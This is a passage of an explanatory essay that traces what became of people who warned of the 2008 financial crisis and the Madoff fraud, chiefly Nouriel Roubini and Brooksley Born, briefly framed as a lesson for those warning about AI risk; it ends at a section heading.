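# What became of the people who warned of the 2008 crisis and the Madoff fraud, and what it suggests about AI risk warners

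## The crisis, the fraud and what it means for a warner to gain authority

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began in the US housing market and grew into what was then the country's deepest recession since the Second World War. In December 2008, Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, confessed to a fraud that he put at some $50 billion. A number of people had warned of one or the other, and those with the power to act had mostly dismissed them. A *warner* here is a person who stated a danger publicly, or to the responsible authority, before it materialised. Events proved several of them right, but what happened to them afterwards is less well known than their warnings. The question has come up again because people who warn that advanced AI could escape human control want to know whether being proved right makes others listen.

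### From the housing boom to the failure of Lehman Brothers

Average US house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006. Over the same years, household mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 percent of GDP, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, an essay on the Federal Reserve's history website. Part of the growth came from *subprime* mortgages, loans to people lenders would once have turned away for a poor credit record or a small down payment. Lenders made these loans because they did not have to keep them. They pooled the mortgages and sold investors *mortgage-backed securities*, which are claims on the borrowers' repayments.

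Duca's *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* explains why the arrangement looked safe for so long. While prices rose, a borrower who fell behind could sell the house at a gain or borrow more against its higher value, so few bad loans turned into losses for investors. Many of the measures of loan quality then in use were also based on older, safer kinds of mortgage.

The securities came in slices, or *tranches*. Holders of the top tranche had first claim on the repayments, and holders of the lower ones absorbed the first losses. Securities firms then bought lower-rated tranches from many different pools, combined them into a new pool and sliced that into tranches too. The product was called a *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO). According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up in 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis, the firms hoped that mixing the assets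 would spread the risk.

Financial firms also traded derivatives based on these securities. A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on another asset, rate or index. Two parties agree an *over-the-counter* (OTC) derivative privately rather than trading it on an exchange, so outsiders cannot easily see who owes what to whom. The kind that mattered most in 2008 was the *credit default swap*, which works much like insurance in that the seller promises to pay if a loan or security defaults or loses value. The insurance company AIG sold much of this protection on mortgage securities, and no rule required it to set capital aside against the claims. Credit default swaps also made it possible to build *synthetic* CDOs, which held no mortgages and were bets on how other people's mortgage securities would perform. Several investors could bet on the same security, which multiplied the losses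 when it failed.

House prices peaked around the start of 2007 and fell by more than a fifth over the next four years, so borrowers in trouble could no longer get out of it by selling or refinancing. New Century, a leading subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, and that August the strain reached the short-term markets in which financial firms borrowed. In the spring of 2008, JPMorgan Chase took over the investment bank Bear Stearns with help from the Federal Reserve. That summer the government seized Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two federally sponsored companies that bought and insured mortgages. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy in September, and the Federal Reserve rescued AIG the next day. US output fell by 4.3 percent from peak to trough, and unemployment rose from under 5 percent to 10 percent. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of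 2010, the main US financial reform law of the period.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that financiers and officials had ignored the warnings. Six Democrats supported the conclusions and four Republicans dissented, CBS News reported, and witnesses including Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had told the panel that nobody could have averted the crisis. If Bernanke was right, heeding the warners would have done little more than help some people avoid losses.

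### Madoff's confession

Madoff ran a respected stockbroking firm and, on a separate floor, a secretive business that managed other people's money. On December 10, 2008, he told two senior employees that the second business was "all just one big lie", and he was arrested the next day, according to *Investment Adviser and Former Chairman of NASDAQ Stock Market Arrested* (2008), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. He called the business a *Ponzi scheme*. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2008), which regulates US securities markets, the employees understood him to mean that for years he had paid returns to some investors with money from others. *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), by the SEC's own Office of Inspector General, found that a proper investigation at any time from June 1992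 onwards could have exposed the scheme.

### Three kinds of warning

The people who were "right about 2008" did different things, though they tend to be grouped together. The differences affect how much a listener could have been expected to believe them at the time and how much credit they deserve afterwards.

On September 7, 2006, Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that he saw "essentially a recession coming by next year", that its likelihood was very high, and that interest rate cuts would not prevent it. The Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom* reproduces the passage and notes that the speech is often misreported. Roubini (2009), in *Prof Nouriel Roubini, Stern School of Business*, recalled "clear scepticism" among the few hundred staff who heard him. They could weigh his reasons but could not yet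 verify his forecast, so it was not obviously foolish to stay sceptical and wait. The recession began in December 2007, the last month of the period he had forecast.

Later accounts also tend to make forecasts look better than they were. BusinessLIVE's *Dr Doom’s forecast of an economic depression cannot be ignored* (2020) describes Roubini as having warned the IMF of an event that could ruin the global financial system, a much stronger claim than the recession he forecast in his closing summary. Institutional Economics' *Nouriel Roubini’s Secret IMF Speech* relates that an earlier sceptic, Eric Falkenstein, looked for the text of the speech to check whether it contained the warning of financial contagion for which Roubini was by then famous. Any warner should be judged on what they said before the event.

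Brooksley Born warned that a rule might be missing. She chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and, since 2010, of most swaps. On May 7, 1998, her agency asked for public comment on whether its light treatment of OTC derivatives still made sense for a market with a notional value of over $28 trillion. (*Notional value* is the face amount used to calculate payments, and is usually far more than the parties stand to lose.) The CFTC (1998) pointed to large recent losses and the market's rapid growth, but it did not predict a crash, and it said it was open to evidence for looser rules as well as tighter ones. Even so, the Treasury secretary, the Federal Reserve chairman and the SEC chairman announced "grave concerns" the same day in *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998). By July the Treasury was proposing a law to stop the CFTC from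 acting, and Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, was urging a Senate committee to think hard before agreeing.

A claim like Born's is hard to prove even in hindsight, because it concerns what would have happened under a rule that nobody made. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission held that OTC derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis, and a later chairman of the CFTC told it that they had played a central role. But *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (Hennessey, 2011) maintained that derivatives other than credit derivatives "did not in any meaningful way cause or contribute to" the crisis. Born's inquiry had covered derivatives on every sort of asset, rate and index. If Hennessey is right, the case for her foresight rests on credit derivatives alone, though it is still strong given what happened at AIG.

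Harry Markopolos warned the SEC about a fraud that was already happening. He worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to copy Madoff's strategy, which supposedly combined shares with stock-index options, but he could not make the numbers work. One of his checks, which took under half an hour, showed that too few of the relevant options existed for Madoff to be doing what he said he was doing, according to Markopolos (2009), in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*. The SEC could have tested the claim without trusting his arithmetic by asking a third party whether the trades had taken place. In 1992, SEC staff sought the records of the central depository for share trades but got them from Madoff, according to the SEC's inspector general in Kotz (2009), *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. Kotz thought there was an excellent chance that the scheme would have come to light that year if they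 had gone to the depository itself.

Officials who ignored Roubini could say that the future is uncertain, and those who opposed Born could say they disagreed with her about regulation, but those who ignored Markopolos had neither excuse. Markopolos also deserves the most credit for being right, because a correct forecast may be luck, while a correct claim about how many options are outstanding is unlikely to be.

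### Five measures of standing

*Vindication* is public recognition that a warning was right, whether or not the warner gains from it. *Standing* is the warner's authority afterwards. It has at least five parts, each with a sign an outsider can look for.

| Measure | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Attention | More interviews, invitations and profiles than before the event |
| Honours | A named prize, award or grant that cites the warning or the work behind it |
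| Office | Appointment to a post with power to decide, as opposed to a seat on a panel |
| Adoption of the remedy | A law, rule or procedure that does what the warner had asked for |
| Trust in later warnings | People with decisions to make act on the next warning, or change their plans because of it |

A warner can gain one kind of authority without the others. Five years after Lehman collapsed, The Irish Times' *Financial crisis* reported on several economists who had seen trouble coming. Roubini was in the news because he had been ordered to remove a giant hot tub from the roof of his Manhattan penthouse. Raghuram Rajan, who had warned in 2005 that bankers had incentives to take dangerous risks, had just become governor of India's central bank. Steve Keen, an Australian academic, had received a prize from an economics journal and a grant of almost $250,000 to build a program for predicting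 crashes. All three had given their warnings by 2006, but their rewards had little in common.

One reason is that different people control press attention, appointments and legislation. An editor who quotes a famous pessimist risks little. A president or prime minister who appoints one gives away power, and so will consider loyalty, temperament and the votes for confirmation as well as foresight. Once a collapse has made the need for a remedy plain, a legislature can adopt it without considering who first proposed it, so a law that matches an old warning is weak evidence that the warner influenced it. Some warnings also don't include a remedy. Roubini's forecast contained no rule for Congress to pass. Markopolos had asked for an investigation, which Madoff's confession overtook, so in his case we should look at whether the SEC changed how it handles such reports.

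Trust in later warnings is the hardest of the five to observe, and attention is easily mistaken for it. In 2020 BusinessLIVE argued that Roubini's new prediction of a depression could not be ignored because of his warning in 2006. That shows a columnist's trust. A warner presumably wants the kind of trust that would be shown only if a finance ministry or a pension fund changed its plans in response to a warning.

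When a warner's authority is measured matters as much as how. Counting from the autumn of 2008, the useful times to measure it are about one, five and fifteen years later, in 2009, 2013 and 2023. After one year, the measure mostly captures praise. The Washington Times (2009) reported that in February 2009 members of Congress praised Markopolos for his doggedness and one said the SEC had received the case "on a silver platter", but no one could yet tell whether the agency would change. By the fifth year, legislatures have passed their laws and governments have filled their posts. Only after about fifteen years have enough of a warner's later predictions come due to judge whether people were wise to keep listening. A reputation can also outlast the evidence for it, or at least stop depending on new evidence. Nouriel Roubini's website still introduces him first as the man who warned in 2006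 of the crash.

### Who gets remembered

Any list of people whose warnings proved right is biased, because we remember the ones who became famous and forget the ones who stayed obscure, along with almost everyone whose warnings were wrong.

The Madoff affair gives a rare look at the second group, because the SEC's inspector general, Kotz, went through the agency's files. He counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, besides two sceptical press articles in 2001. Markopolos, the only Madoff warner the public remembers, wrote just one of the six, which reached the SEC in three versions. Another came in 2003 from a man whom Kotz describes only as a respected hedge fund manager, and it led to a botched examination. Others came from an anonymous investor who had taken out more than $5 million on suspicion alone, and from a "concerned citizen" who wrote in 2006 and again in 2008.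 Kotz also counted internal e-mails that SEC examiners had come across from another firm, whose employees had worked out for themselves that Madoff could not be trading as he claimed. Markopolos had help too. He testified that Neil Chelo checked the mathematics, Frank Casey tracked the funds that fed Madoff money, and the journalist Michael Ocrant went to see Madoff.

There is no such file for the people who were wrong. The economist Dirk Bezemer's survey of who foresaw the crisis lists those who got it right and leaves out everyone who predicted a crash that never came. Judging forecasts only after a disaster creates a distortion that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

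So we cannot use the well-documented cases to estimate how likely a correct warner is to be rewarded. They are better evidence of the limits of reward, because they involve the warners who benefited most from fame. Whatever these people failed to get, the hedge fund manager and the concerned citizen probably failed to get too.

Roubini is worth following because he had more attention than anyone else and kept forecasting in public, which leaves a record to check. Born proposed a remedy that can be compared with the later law. Markopolos came closest to having proof, and later made a second large accusation against a different target. Rajan, William White and Paul Moore all held posts in established institutions when they gave their warnings. Rajan was chief economist of the IMF, White was at the Bank for International Settlements (the central banks' own bank), and Moore was a risk manager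 at the British bank HBOS. Only Moore was warning about his own employer, and the three men's careers took very different turns. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, and Michael Burry, a fund manager who bet against subprime mortgages, worked in markets, where clients can judge the next call and check it against prices fairly soon.

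## Nouriel Roubini: fame that outlasted a mixed forecasting record

Nouriel Roubini studied crises abroad before he turned to the US housing market. According to *Seeing Crises Clearly*, a profile in an IMF magazine (Loungani, 2009), he ran a free web page in the late 1990s that collected news and papers on the Asian financial crisis, and he advised the US Treasury from 1999 to 2001. He told Loungani that from 2005 the United States looked to him like a developing economy that had somehow not collapsed yet, because of its high asset prices, lax lending and heavy foreign borrowing.

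### From a run on the dollar to a housing bust

Roubini's most frequent early forecast was a dollar collapse that never came, and the dollar rose when a recession did arrive. The United States bought far more from abroad than it sold, and foreign central banks covered part of the gap by buying US government bonds. Roubini feared that they would start moving their money into other currencies, causing the dollar to fall sharply, interest rates to jump and the country to go into a deep recession. The writer Damien Hoffman traced this forecast through press reports from March 2005 to February 2006, and Crossing Wall Street's *Nouriel Roubini, the Prophet* reprinted the results in August 2009.

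Hoffman thought that Roubini had picked the wrong cause and dropped it in the summer of 2006, which is probably too harsh. Davidson (2012), in *It Is Safe To Resume Ignoring The Prophets Of Doom....Right?*, remembered interviewing him in 2005, when he wanted to talk about American homeowners. Davidson's seven-year-old memory is weaker evidence than Hoffman's dated articles, but the two are compatible if Roubini was already worried about housing but reporters printed his worry about the dollar. The dollar scenario was also quite conventional, so much of the profession shared Roubini's mistake, though not his success. In 2007 the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland consulted four economists, one of them from Roubini's own firm, and Economic Commentary, the bank's bulletin, reported that they saw a rapid fall in the dollar as the biggest international risk to US monetary policy.

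By August 2006 he was giving newspapers a long list of dangers that included hedge funds, housing, the trade deficit, unrest in the Middle East and terrorism. According to the IMF's *Meet Dr. Doom* (2006), a report in its newsletter that October, he told an IMF audience in September that the US economy faced three threats: a housing bust, expensive oil and rising interest rates. He thought housing mattered most. Americans had been borrowing against their homes to pay for other things and would have to cut back once prices stopped rising. He argued that lower interest rates wouldn't rescue the economy, because it already had too many houses and consumer durables, just as it had had too much technology equipment in 2001. Other countries would suffer too, because they depended on selling to Americans. Loungani later wrote that Roubini put the risk of a US recession in 2007 at more than 50 percent.

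Institutional Economics reported that Falkenstein, the sceptic who went looking for the speech, guessed it would mention all sorts of dangers that never materialised. The newsletter does not support his guess, since the talk it describes follows one chain of cause and effect. The guess fits the August interviews much better.

The newsletter's one-page account doesn't mention banks, mortgage securities or failing financial firms, though a report that short leaves a lot out. In a 2007 post, which Wenxuecity's *Revisiting Predictions Made a Year Ago* reproduces, Roubini maintained that in August and September 2006 he had forecast a credit crunch as well as a housing bust.

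The financial side is much clearer in his second IMF talk, on September 13, 2007. The IMF's *The Risk of a U.S. Hard Landing* (2007), the notice for the event, assured readers that the staff listened to outside opinions, "even contrarian ones". The record of the seminar from the IMF (2007) shows him setting out a sequence:

1. More than half of the mortgages made in 2005 and 2006 had reckless features, such as no down payment or no check on the borrower, so losses would spread well beyond subprime loans.
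2. Lenders had packaged the loans into securities so opaque that nobody knew who would bear those losses, and financial firms had stopped trusting one another.
3. Tighter credit would push down house prices and spending, which would cause more losses and make credit tighter still.
4. The Federal Reserve could limit the damage but not prevent a recession, partly because much of the trouble lay in hedge funds, investment banks and other firms outside its usual reach.

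He expected house prices to fall by at least 15 to 20 percent, and they did. His forecast described the next year well, but short-term lending had already seized up the month before his forecast, so he was partly describing a crisis that had begun. He also told the IMF that he was "not expecting a global recession", only a marked slowdown, and he had said much the same in 2006. *Foresights*, the list of achievements on his website, nevertheless credits him with warning of a global recession.

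### Banerji's objection

The other speaker at the 2006 seminar was Anirvan Banerji of the Economic Cycle Research Institute, a forecasting group in New York. According to the IMF's report from the time, Banerji praised Roubini for challenging a complacent consensus but called his method "forecasting by analogy". Roubini had likened 2006 to early 2001, just before a recession, while other forecasters preferred the mid-1990s, when the economy slowed without one. Banerji said that past recessions had begun in many different ways and that it was hard to know which comparison to choose. This is a better argument than the one in the usual story, in which he dismissed Roubini for having no mathematical model. That version appears in EU Referendum's *bucket of hot soapy water* (2008), a blog post that seems to quote a press profile from after the crash.

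Roubini did not have a very good answer to this. He once told an IMF audience that his estimate of the chance of a recession came "out of my nose". He defended "the rigor of my analysis" in an interview for ABC News' *The Man Who Saw It Coming*, and said he used history and experience as well as statistical models. Listeners cannot check a forecast made this way, though the method may be sensible.

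A formal model might have done worse, though. Roubini pointed out in 2007 that US home prices were falling for the first time since the Great Depression, so a model fitted to post-war data would have had no earlier example of such a fall. The financial crises he had studied in other countries were at least relevant examples. Rajan, who had given his own warning in 2005, told Loungani that most academics are afraid to discuss things that are not "neatly nailed in a model", and gave Roubini credit for speaking anyway.

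Banerji was right that the analogy was weak, but events proved it weak in the opposite direction from the one he had in mind. The 2001 recession was mild compared with the one that followed. When Roubini returned to the IMF in 2007, Charles Collyns, who moderated both talks, joked that Roubini had perhaps "not been pessimistic enough".

### Celebrity

Later profiles tend to exaggerate how obscure Roubini was before the crash. When Collyns introduced him in 2006, he said Roubini's website and blog were probably the most widely read economics sites among IMF staff. Roubini was already calling himself "Dr. Doom" by then.

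His wider fame began while the crisis was still building. In February 2008, *Financial Times* columnist Martin Wolf wrote that Roubini's thinking deserved to be taken seriously. The *New York Times Magazine* profiled him that August, a month before Lehman Brothers failed, and Harvard Magazine's *Bearer of Bad News* (2008) called his gloomy predictions "startlingly spot-on". Stephen Mihm, who wrote the *Times* profile, later wrote a book with him.

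By the following spring he was travelling from Istanbul to Davos by way of Dubai, Abu Dhabi, London and Moscow. *Institutional Investor* had ranked him 44th on its list of the 50 most influential people in finance, and he was the only economics professor on it. His old web page had grown into a consultancy with 40 staff. He also appeared in gossip columns, and the business channel CNBC often played disco music when he came on air, according to Entrepreneur's *The Prime of Mr. Nouriel Roubini*.

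Roubini's book *Crisis Economics* came out in 2010. Markets were in trouble again that May, and journalists went back to the man who had predicted the last crisis. Fox's *What Exactly Is Nouriel Roubini Good For?* notes that in a couple of weeks he gave interviews to National Public Radio, the *Financial Times*, *Der Spiegel* and Bill Maher's television show. Fox thought Roubini had done far better than most of his peers but was "a scenario-spinner, not a prophet".

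### The later forecasts

By then he had made some bad mistakes. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, collected the worst from 2008 and 2009 and presented them alongside a study by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who found that economists with the most successful extreme forecasts had poorer records overall. Roubini also made good forecasts, beginning with one about the length of the recession at a 2008 panel recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *World Economic Update*. Gandel (2014), in *Nouriel Roubini*, found him cheerful at a hedge fund conference. CFA Institute's *Nouriel Roubini* (2019) is an interview about debt and cryptocurrencies, and Fortune reviewed his more recent forecasts in August 2024.

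| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | The US recession began in December 2007, will be severe and will last four to six quarters | Right: it lasted six | Council on Foreign Relations |
| October 2008 | The government will have to close financial markets for a week or two | Wrong: no such closure | Keohane |
| January 2009 | Oil will stay below $40 a barrel all year | Wrong: it ended the year just under $80 | Keohane |
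| March 2009 | The S&P 500 index of US shares will fall below 600 that year | Wrong: it closed the year above 1,115, up 23.5 percent | Keohane |
| May 2010 | The United States is still due a debt crisis and a run on the dollar | No date given, so not possible to score | Fox |
| May 2014 | Shares will probably rise for the next few years | Right, despite sharp falls in 2015 and 2016 | Gandel |
| Late 2017 | Cryptocurrencies are a bubble | Right about the crash: bitcoin lost almost 85 percent of its peak value | CFA Institute |
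| March 2019 | There will probably be no global recession this year | Right | CFA Institute |
| 2022 to early 2023 | A severe recession and a debt crisis with high inflation are coming | Wrong: the US economy kept growing, and he softened the forecast in September 2023 | Fortune |
| August 2024 | The US economy will not have a hard landing soon | Right for the year that followed | Fortune |

The table can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody chose these forecasts at random. Keohane was looking for failures. *Foresights* includes none of the failures listed here, and it credits Roubini with predicting that Greece would keep the euro, although in 2012 he predicted that Greece would be forced out. Its claim about inflation is fair, however. In 2021 he warned that supply problems and loose policy could bring years of rising prices and weak growth, and by that December US inflation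 had reached 6.8 percent, though the weak growth was slower to appear.

Even so, his three precise forecasts for late 2008 and 2009 were all far too gloomy. He made them when his reputation was at its height and people had most reason to act on what he said. An investor who sold shares in March 2009 because of him, and stayed out, missed the recovery. His 2022 recession forecast was also too gloomy, although most of Wall Street made the same mistake.

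Several of his clearest later successes were predictions that nothing terrible would happen. He deserves some credit for these, especially the one in August 2024, when share prices were tumbling and he told Bloomberg that markets had signalled far more recessions than had occurred. But such predictions are easier to get right than warnings of a crisis, because most years have no recession.

Roubini's record on cryptocurrency is harder to judge. He attacked it loudly near the top of the market and testified against it to the Senate Banking Committee, and the price collapsed. That is as accurate as a bubble call usually gets. But in 2019 he also told the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, that the technology had "absolutely no basis for success" and that the bubble was over. Bitcoin has since traded at several times its 2017 peak. He could still be right that it has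 no fundamental value, but anyone who believed him that the boom was over would have been badly wrong about the price.

### Was he a perpetual pessimist?

A *perpetual pessimist* predicts trouble in nearly every period and so is right whenever trouble comes. In Entrepreneur's profile, Nariman Behravesh, chief economist of the forecasting firm IHS Global Insight, accused Roubini of this, saying he had been gloomy for ten years and "eventually something was going to be right". Banerji made a similar argument after the crash, saying that recessions occur about every five years, so anyone who forecasts one every year will eventually be right.

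If a recession starts in one year out of five, as Banerji's figure suggests, a person who picks a year at random has roughly a 20 percent chance of being right. Someone who repeats the forecast three years running has about a 49 percent chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.8³), assuming the years are independent. So Roubini's correct forecast that a recession would begin in 2007 is not very impressive on its own.

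He also named the cause, which is harder. The previous recession had started with technology companies, and another forecaster might have expected the next to start with oil, terrorism or the dollar. The credit he deserves depends on how many causes he named. He deserves little for the August 2006 interviews, because he listed so many dangers that one was fairly likely to come true. He deserves much more for the September talk, where he put housing first and explained how falling prices would affect the rest of the economy. His forecast about banks and lending deserves less credit than his admirers give it, because he gave his fullest account after the credit markets had frozen.

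His later record does not fit the label of perpetual pessimist either. He proposed the nickname "Dr. Boom" for himself in 2014 and played down a market panic in 2024. By 2025, according to *Foresights*, he was arguing that new technology would help the US economy more than tariffs would hurt it, and that the dollar would remain dominant, which is nearly the reverse of what he feared twenty years earlier. He told the CFA Institute that he was "neither negative, pessimist, nor optimist". The evidence supports a weaker criticism, that he leans towards gloom and that his largest errors come from it.

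Roubini's fame lasted partly because some of his warnings had no deadline. Fox remarked that Roubini was clever enough not to put a date on his dollar crisis, and so would not fade like Elaine Garzarelli, a star forecaster of an earlier crash. Roubini did date other warnings, and those dates passed without the events he predicted. But interviewers have time to mention only one achievement when they introduce a guest, and for Roubini they always choose his 2008 forecast.

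### What he gained

Roubini has received as much attention as anyone could, and it has lasted. His website now carries a warning to fans about swindlers who use AI to imitate his voice and face. His honours were mostly magazine rankings, which reflect prominence as much as good judgement. *Foreign Policy* placed him fourth among its leading global thinkers, and Bocconi University in Milan, where he took his first degree, named him its alumnus of the year for 2009.

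Roubini served in government before the warning that made him famous, but he appears to have held no public office since 2008. This is not clear evidence that he was rejected, because he may not have wanted a post. He told Loungani in 2009 that he was unlikely to join the Obama administration because he had grown used to writing freely and would find it hard to have somebody clear every word.

He can claim little credit for remedies. At the 2007 seminar he called for stronger supervision of banks, clearer valuation of complex securities and an end to conflicts of interest at the rating agencies. The reforms after the crisis partly did this, but so many people wanted them that there is little reason to credit him. His more distinctive proposal, published in the *Washington Post* in 2009, was that the government should nationalise failing banks, but it did not do so with the big banks. He has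 a better claim from before he was famous. In 1993 he and two co-authors criticised the European Union's limits on budget deficits for ignoring the state of the economy. Governments relaxed the rules in 2005, and he told Loungani that he felt vindicated.

The evidence on whether people trusted his later warnings is mixed. People with power met him, and some still pay for his views. He is a professor emeritus at New York University, runs a consultancy called Roubini Macro Associates, and works as chief economist at the investment firm Atlas Capital Team and as senior economic strategist to the hedge fund Hudson Bay Capital. But his first and larger consultancy was still unprofitable in 2011 and closed in 2016. He said clients in that business wanted someone who was right every day and did not care that he had made a good call years before. He also doesn't seem to bet much on market forecasts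 himself. He told the CFA Institute that he keeps most of his investments in cheap index funds, which follow the market.

None of these accounts identifies a government or central bank that changed a decision after 2008 because of Roubini's warnings. The closest case is earlier. Collyns told Loungani that Roubini's views had helped persuade the IMF "early on" to worry about the world economy. This was a friendly remark in the IMF's own magazine, and the IMF cannot have changed its view very quickly, because in October 2006 John Lipsky, its second-in-command, still described its main forecast as benign. If Collyns was right, Roubini's best-documented influence on an official institution came when most people thought he was wrong.

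## Brooksley Born: her remedy became law, but she did not return to regulatory office

Unlike Roubini, Brooksley Born held an official post when she gave her warning. She had run the derivatives practice at the law firm Arnold & Porter before she took over the CFTC in August 1996. In her first speech as chair, she said the government should police the private derivatives market only for fraud and manipulation, and in 1997 she told Congress that she had no plans to change the existing exemptions. By May 1998 she had decided that regulation of the market needed another look. In the CFTC's announcement, she cited "substantial changes" in the market over the past few years.

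### Seventy-five questions about a $29 trillion market

A *swap* is an agreement to exchange payments over time, such as a fixed rate of interest for one that moves with the market. In January 1993 the CFTC exempted most swaps from its rules, except those against fraud and manipulation. The exemption applied only if the parties were institutions or wealthy individuals, each side took the other's creditworthiness into account, the contract was not a standard product, and nobody could trade it on a common platform.

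The CFTC's concept release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), gives the agency's reasons for reopening the subject five years later. The interest rate and currency contracts then outstanding had a notional value of $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994, though their market value was only about 3 percent of that, or $860 billion. Some swaps had become so standardised that firms might struggle to tell whether the contracts still qualified for the exemption. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had also counted 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives, and 58 percent of these raised concerns about how the dealer had sold the contract.

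The agency asked 75 numbered questions. Many were factual, such as how much firms used swaps to reduce risk and how much to speculate. Others covered individual tools of regulation, including dealer registration, record-keeping, reporting and sales rules.

Several of the questions pointed towards looser rules. The CFTC asked whether to extend the 1993 exemption to swaps that went through a *clearing house*, which stands between the two sides of a contract and guarantees payment if one of them fails. It also suggested that capital requirements, which set how much money a dealer must hold against losses, might be unnecessary. It promised to seek public comment again before adopting any new restriction, and said that none would affect existing contracts.

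Three of the four commissioners voted to publish the release. The fourth, Barbara Holum, agreed that a review was appropriate but thought the release explored kinds of regulation that might not suit a private market.

### Why the questions caused alarm

The objection from Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt on the same day rested on a gap in the law. A *futures contract* is a promise to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. Under US law, a futures contract made outside a regulated exchange was illegal and unenforceable. Nobody had settled whether swaps were futures. If a court decided that they were, the losing side of a swap could refuse to pay. The danger was real, since British judges had already ruled that a local authority's swaps were unlawful.

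Congress had dealt with most of the problem in 1992 by letting the CFTC exempt swaps, because an exempt contract was enforceable even if it was a future. But the CFTC could not exempt futures on company shares and some other securities, so a swap tied to a share was safe only as long as everyone agreed that it was not a future. By asking how it should regulate swaps, the CFTC seemed to imply that they were futures. The three officials said they seriously questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and were worried by reports that its action might increase the legal uncertainty around "certain types" of derivatives. They did not dispute that the market had grown or that customers had lost money.

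The CFTC had tried to reassure people by stating that every existing exemption remained in force, but this did not help the share-linked swaps that it could not exempt. Even so, legal uncertainty was a weak argument against regulation, because Congress could have removed it by declaring swaps enforceable while still letting regulators set conditions for them.

The regulators were also competing for jurisdiction. The SEC had recently proposed lighter rules for securities firms' derivatives businesses, and the CFTC had objected that futures law did not permit some of what the SEC wanted to allow. Many people in the industry saw the CFTC's concept release as a response to the SEC's proposal.

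Others thought Born had already made up her mind. According to InvestmentNews, Representative James Leach, a Republican, complained that the release had "the distinct flavor" of expensive new regulation and that the agency would not rule it out. His suspicion was reasonable, because regulators rarely ask 75 questions about a market they intend to leave alone. Born's admirers also assume she favored regulation. Hughes (2026), in *Greenspan Was the Creator of His Own Disaster*, writes that she wanted basic rules to make the market more stable.

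By Born's account, which Hughes repeats, the deputy Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, telephoned to say he had 13 bankers in his office who thought derivatives rules would cause "the worst financial crisis since World War II". Nobody could test this prediction at the time, because the rules were never introduced. When Congress imposed similar rules after 2010, no such crisis followed, though by then the law had settled that swaps were enforceable.

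In her July 24 testimony to a House committee, *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) said that a pending bill would stop the CFTC from acting even in a market emergency. She also insisted that Congress had given the CFTC sole authority over futures, and that she could not let other regulators decide how to use it. The other regulators replied that banks and securities firms dominated the market and already had regulators, and that dealers would move their business abroad if the CFTC interfered. They wanted any change to wait for a study by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, where Born had one of four votes, alongside the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC.

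### Long-Term Capital Management

Less than two months later, her concern had its first test in Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, which is a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and rich clients. LTCM, whose founders included Nobel laureates in economics, bet on small price differences between related assets and magnified the bets with borrowed money and derivatives. With about $5 billion of its own, it held contracts with a notional value of more than $1 trillion and dealt with fifteen of Wall Street's largest firms. In September 1998 markets moved in ways its models had not allowed for. The fund was so entangled with other Wall Street firms that the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion rescue, as the Los Angeles Times' *Puncturing the myth of Alan Greenspan* (2026) recounts.

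Born later said that LTCM was exactly what she had been worried about. Her warning fit the case well, but not perfectly. The CFTC had asked whether capital requirements might stop derivatives dealers from borrowing too much, but LTCM was a customer of the dealers, so such a rule would not have directly limited its borrowing. A reporting rule might have helped more. The CFTC had also asked whether everyone in the market should file reports, which might have shown regulators how large the fund's positions were.

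Born's timing was good, because on September 11 the CFTC (1998) had extended the deadline for comments on the concept release to October 13, and anyone the rescue had persuaded could still write in. The Securities Industry Association's letter, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), is dated October 13 and begins by disagreeing with the agency.

Congress was not persuaded either. At a House hearing on October 1, some members complimented Born for raising the subject. Representative Maurice Hinchey asked Greenspan how many more failures it would take before some regulation might be appropriate. Greenspan answered that supervision of the market was "quite adequate to maintain a degree of stability in the system". Congress then barred the CFTC from changing its treatment of OTC derivatives until the end of March 1999.

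### Why the near miss did not help her

The bill was already moving through Congress when the fund got into trouble, and everyone who had opposed Born in May was still in office in October. Because they had opposed her publicly, agreeing with her would have meant admitting a mistake within five months.

The rescue also worked, so an event that could have shown the danger of unregulated derivatives instead showed that the Federal Reserve could contain it. Greenspan would have found it much harder to give Hinchey the answer he did if the fund had brought down a large bank.

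In November, newspapers reported that the CFTC was the only federal agency to have received financial statements directly from LTCM, and that it had not shared them with the other regulators. Born had explained to Congress that her authority over the fund extended only to its trading on exchanges. This was a fair defence, and arguably it supported her case for wider powers. But she was in an awkward position, asking for more information about a market when she seems to have done nothing with the information she had.

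The most important reason was probably that people could accept the danger without accepting her remedy. LTCM's failure fitted several explanations, so nobody had to give up the one they started with. In its 1999 report on LTCM, the GAO blamed regulators for failing to coordinate their supervision of the banks and securities firms that had dealt with the fund. It suggested that Congress consider giving the SEC and the CFTC power to supervise whole financial groups, but did not discuss letting the CFTC regulate OTC derivatives. If the problem was careless lending by banks, the natural answer was to supervise banks better, which is roughly what Born's opponents already believed.

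Three of Born's four fellow commissioners also said they supported the ban and would not vote for any action on OTC derivatives while it lasted, so she could no longer have passed a rule even if Congress had let her. She left office on June 1, 1999.

### The Act of 2000

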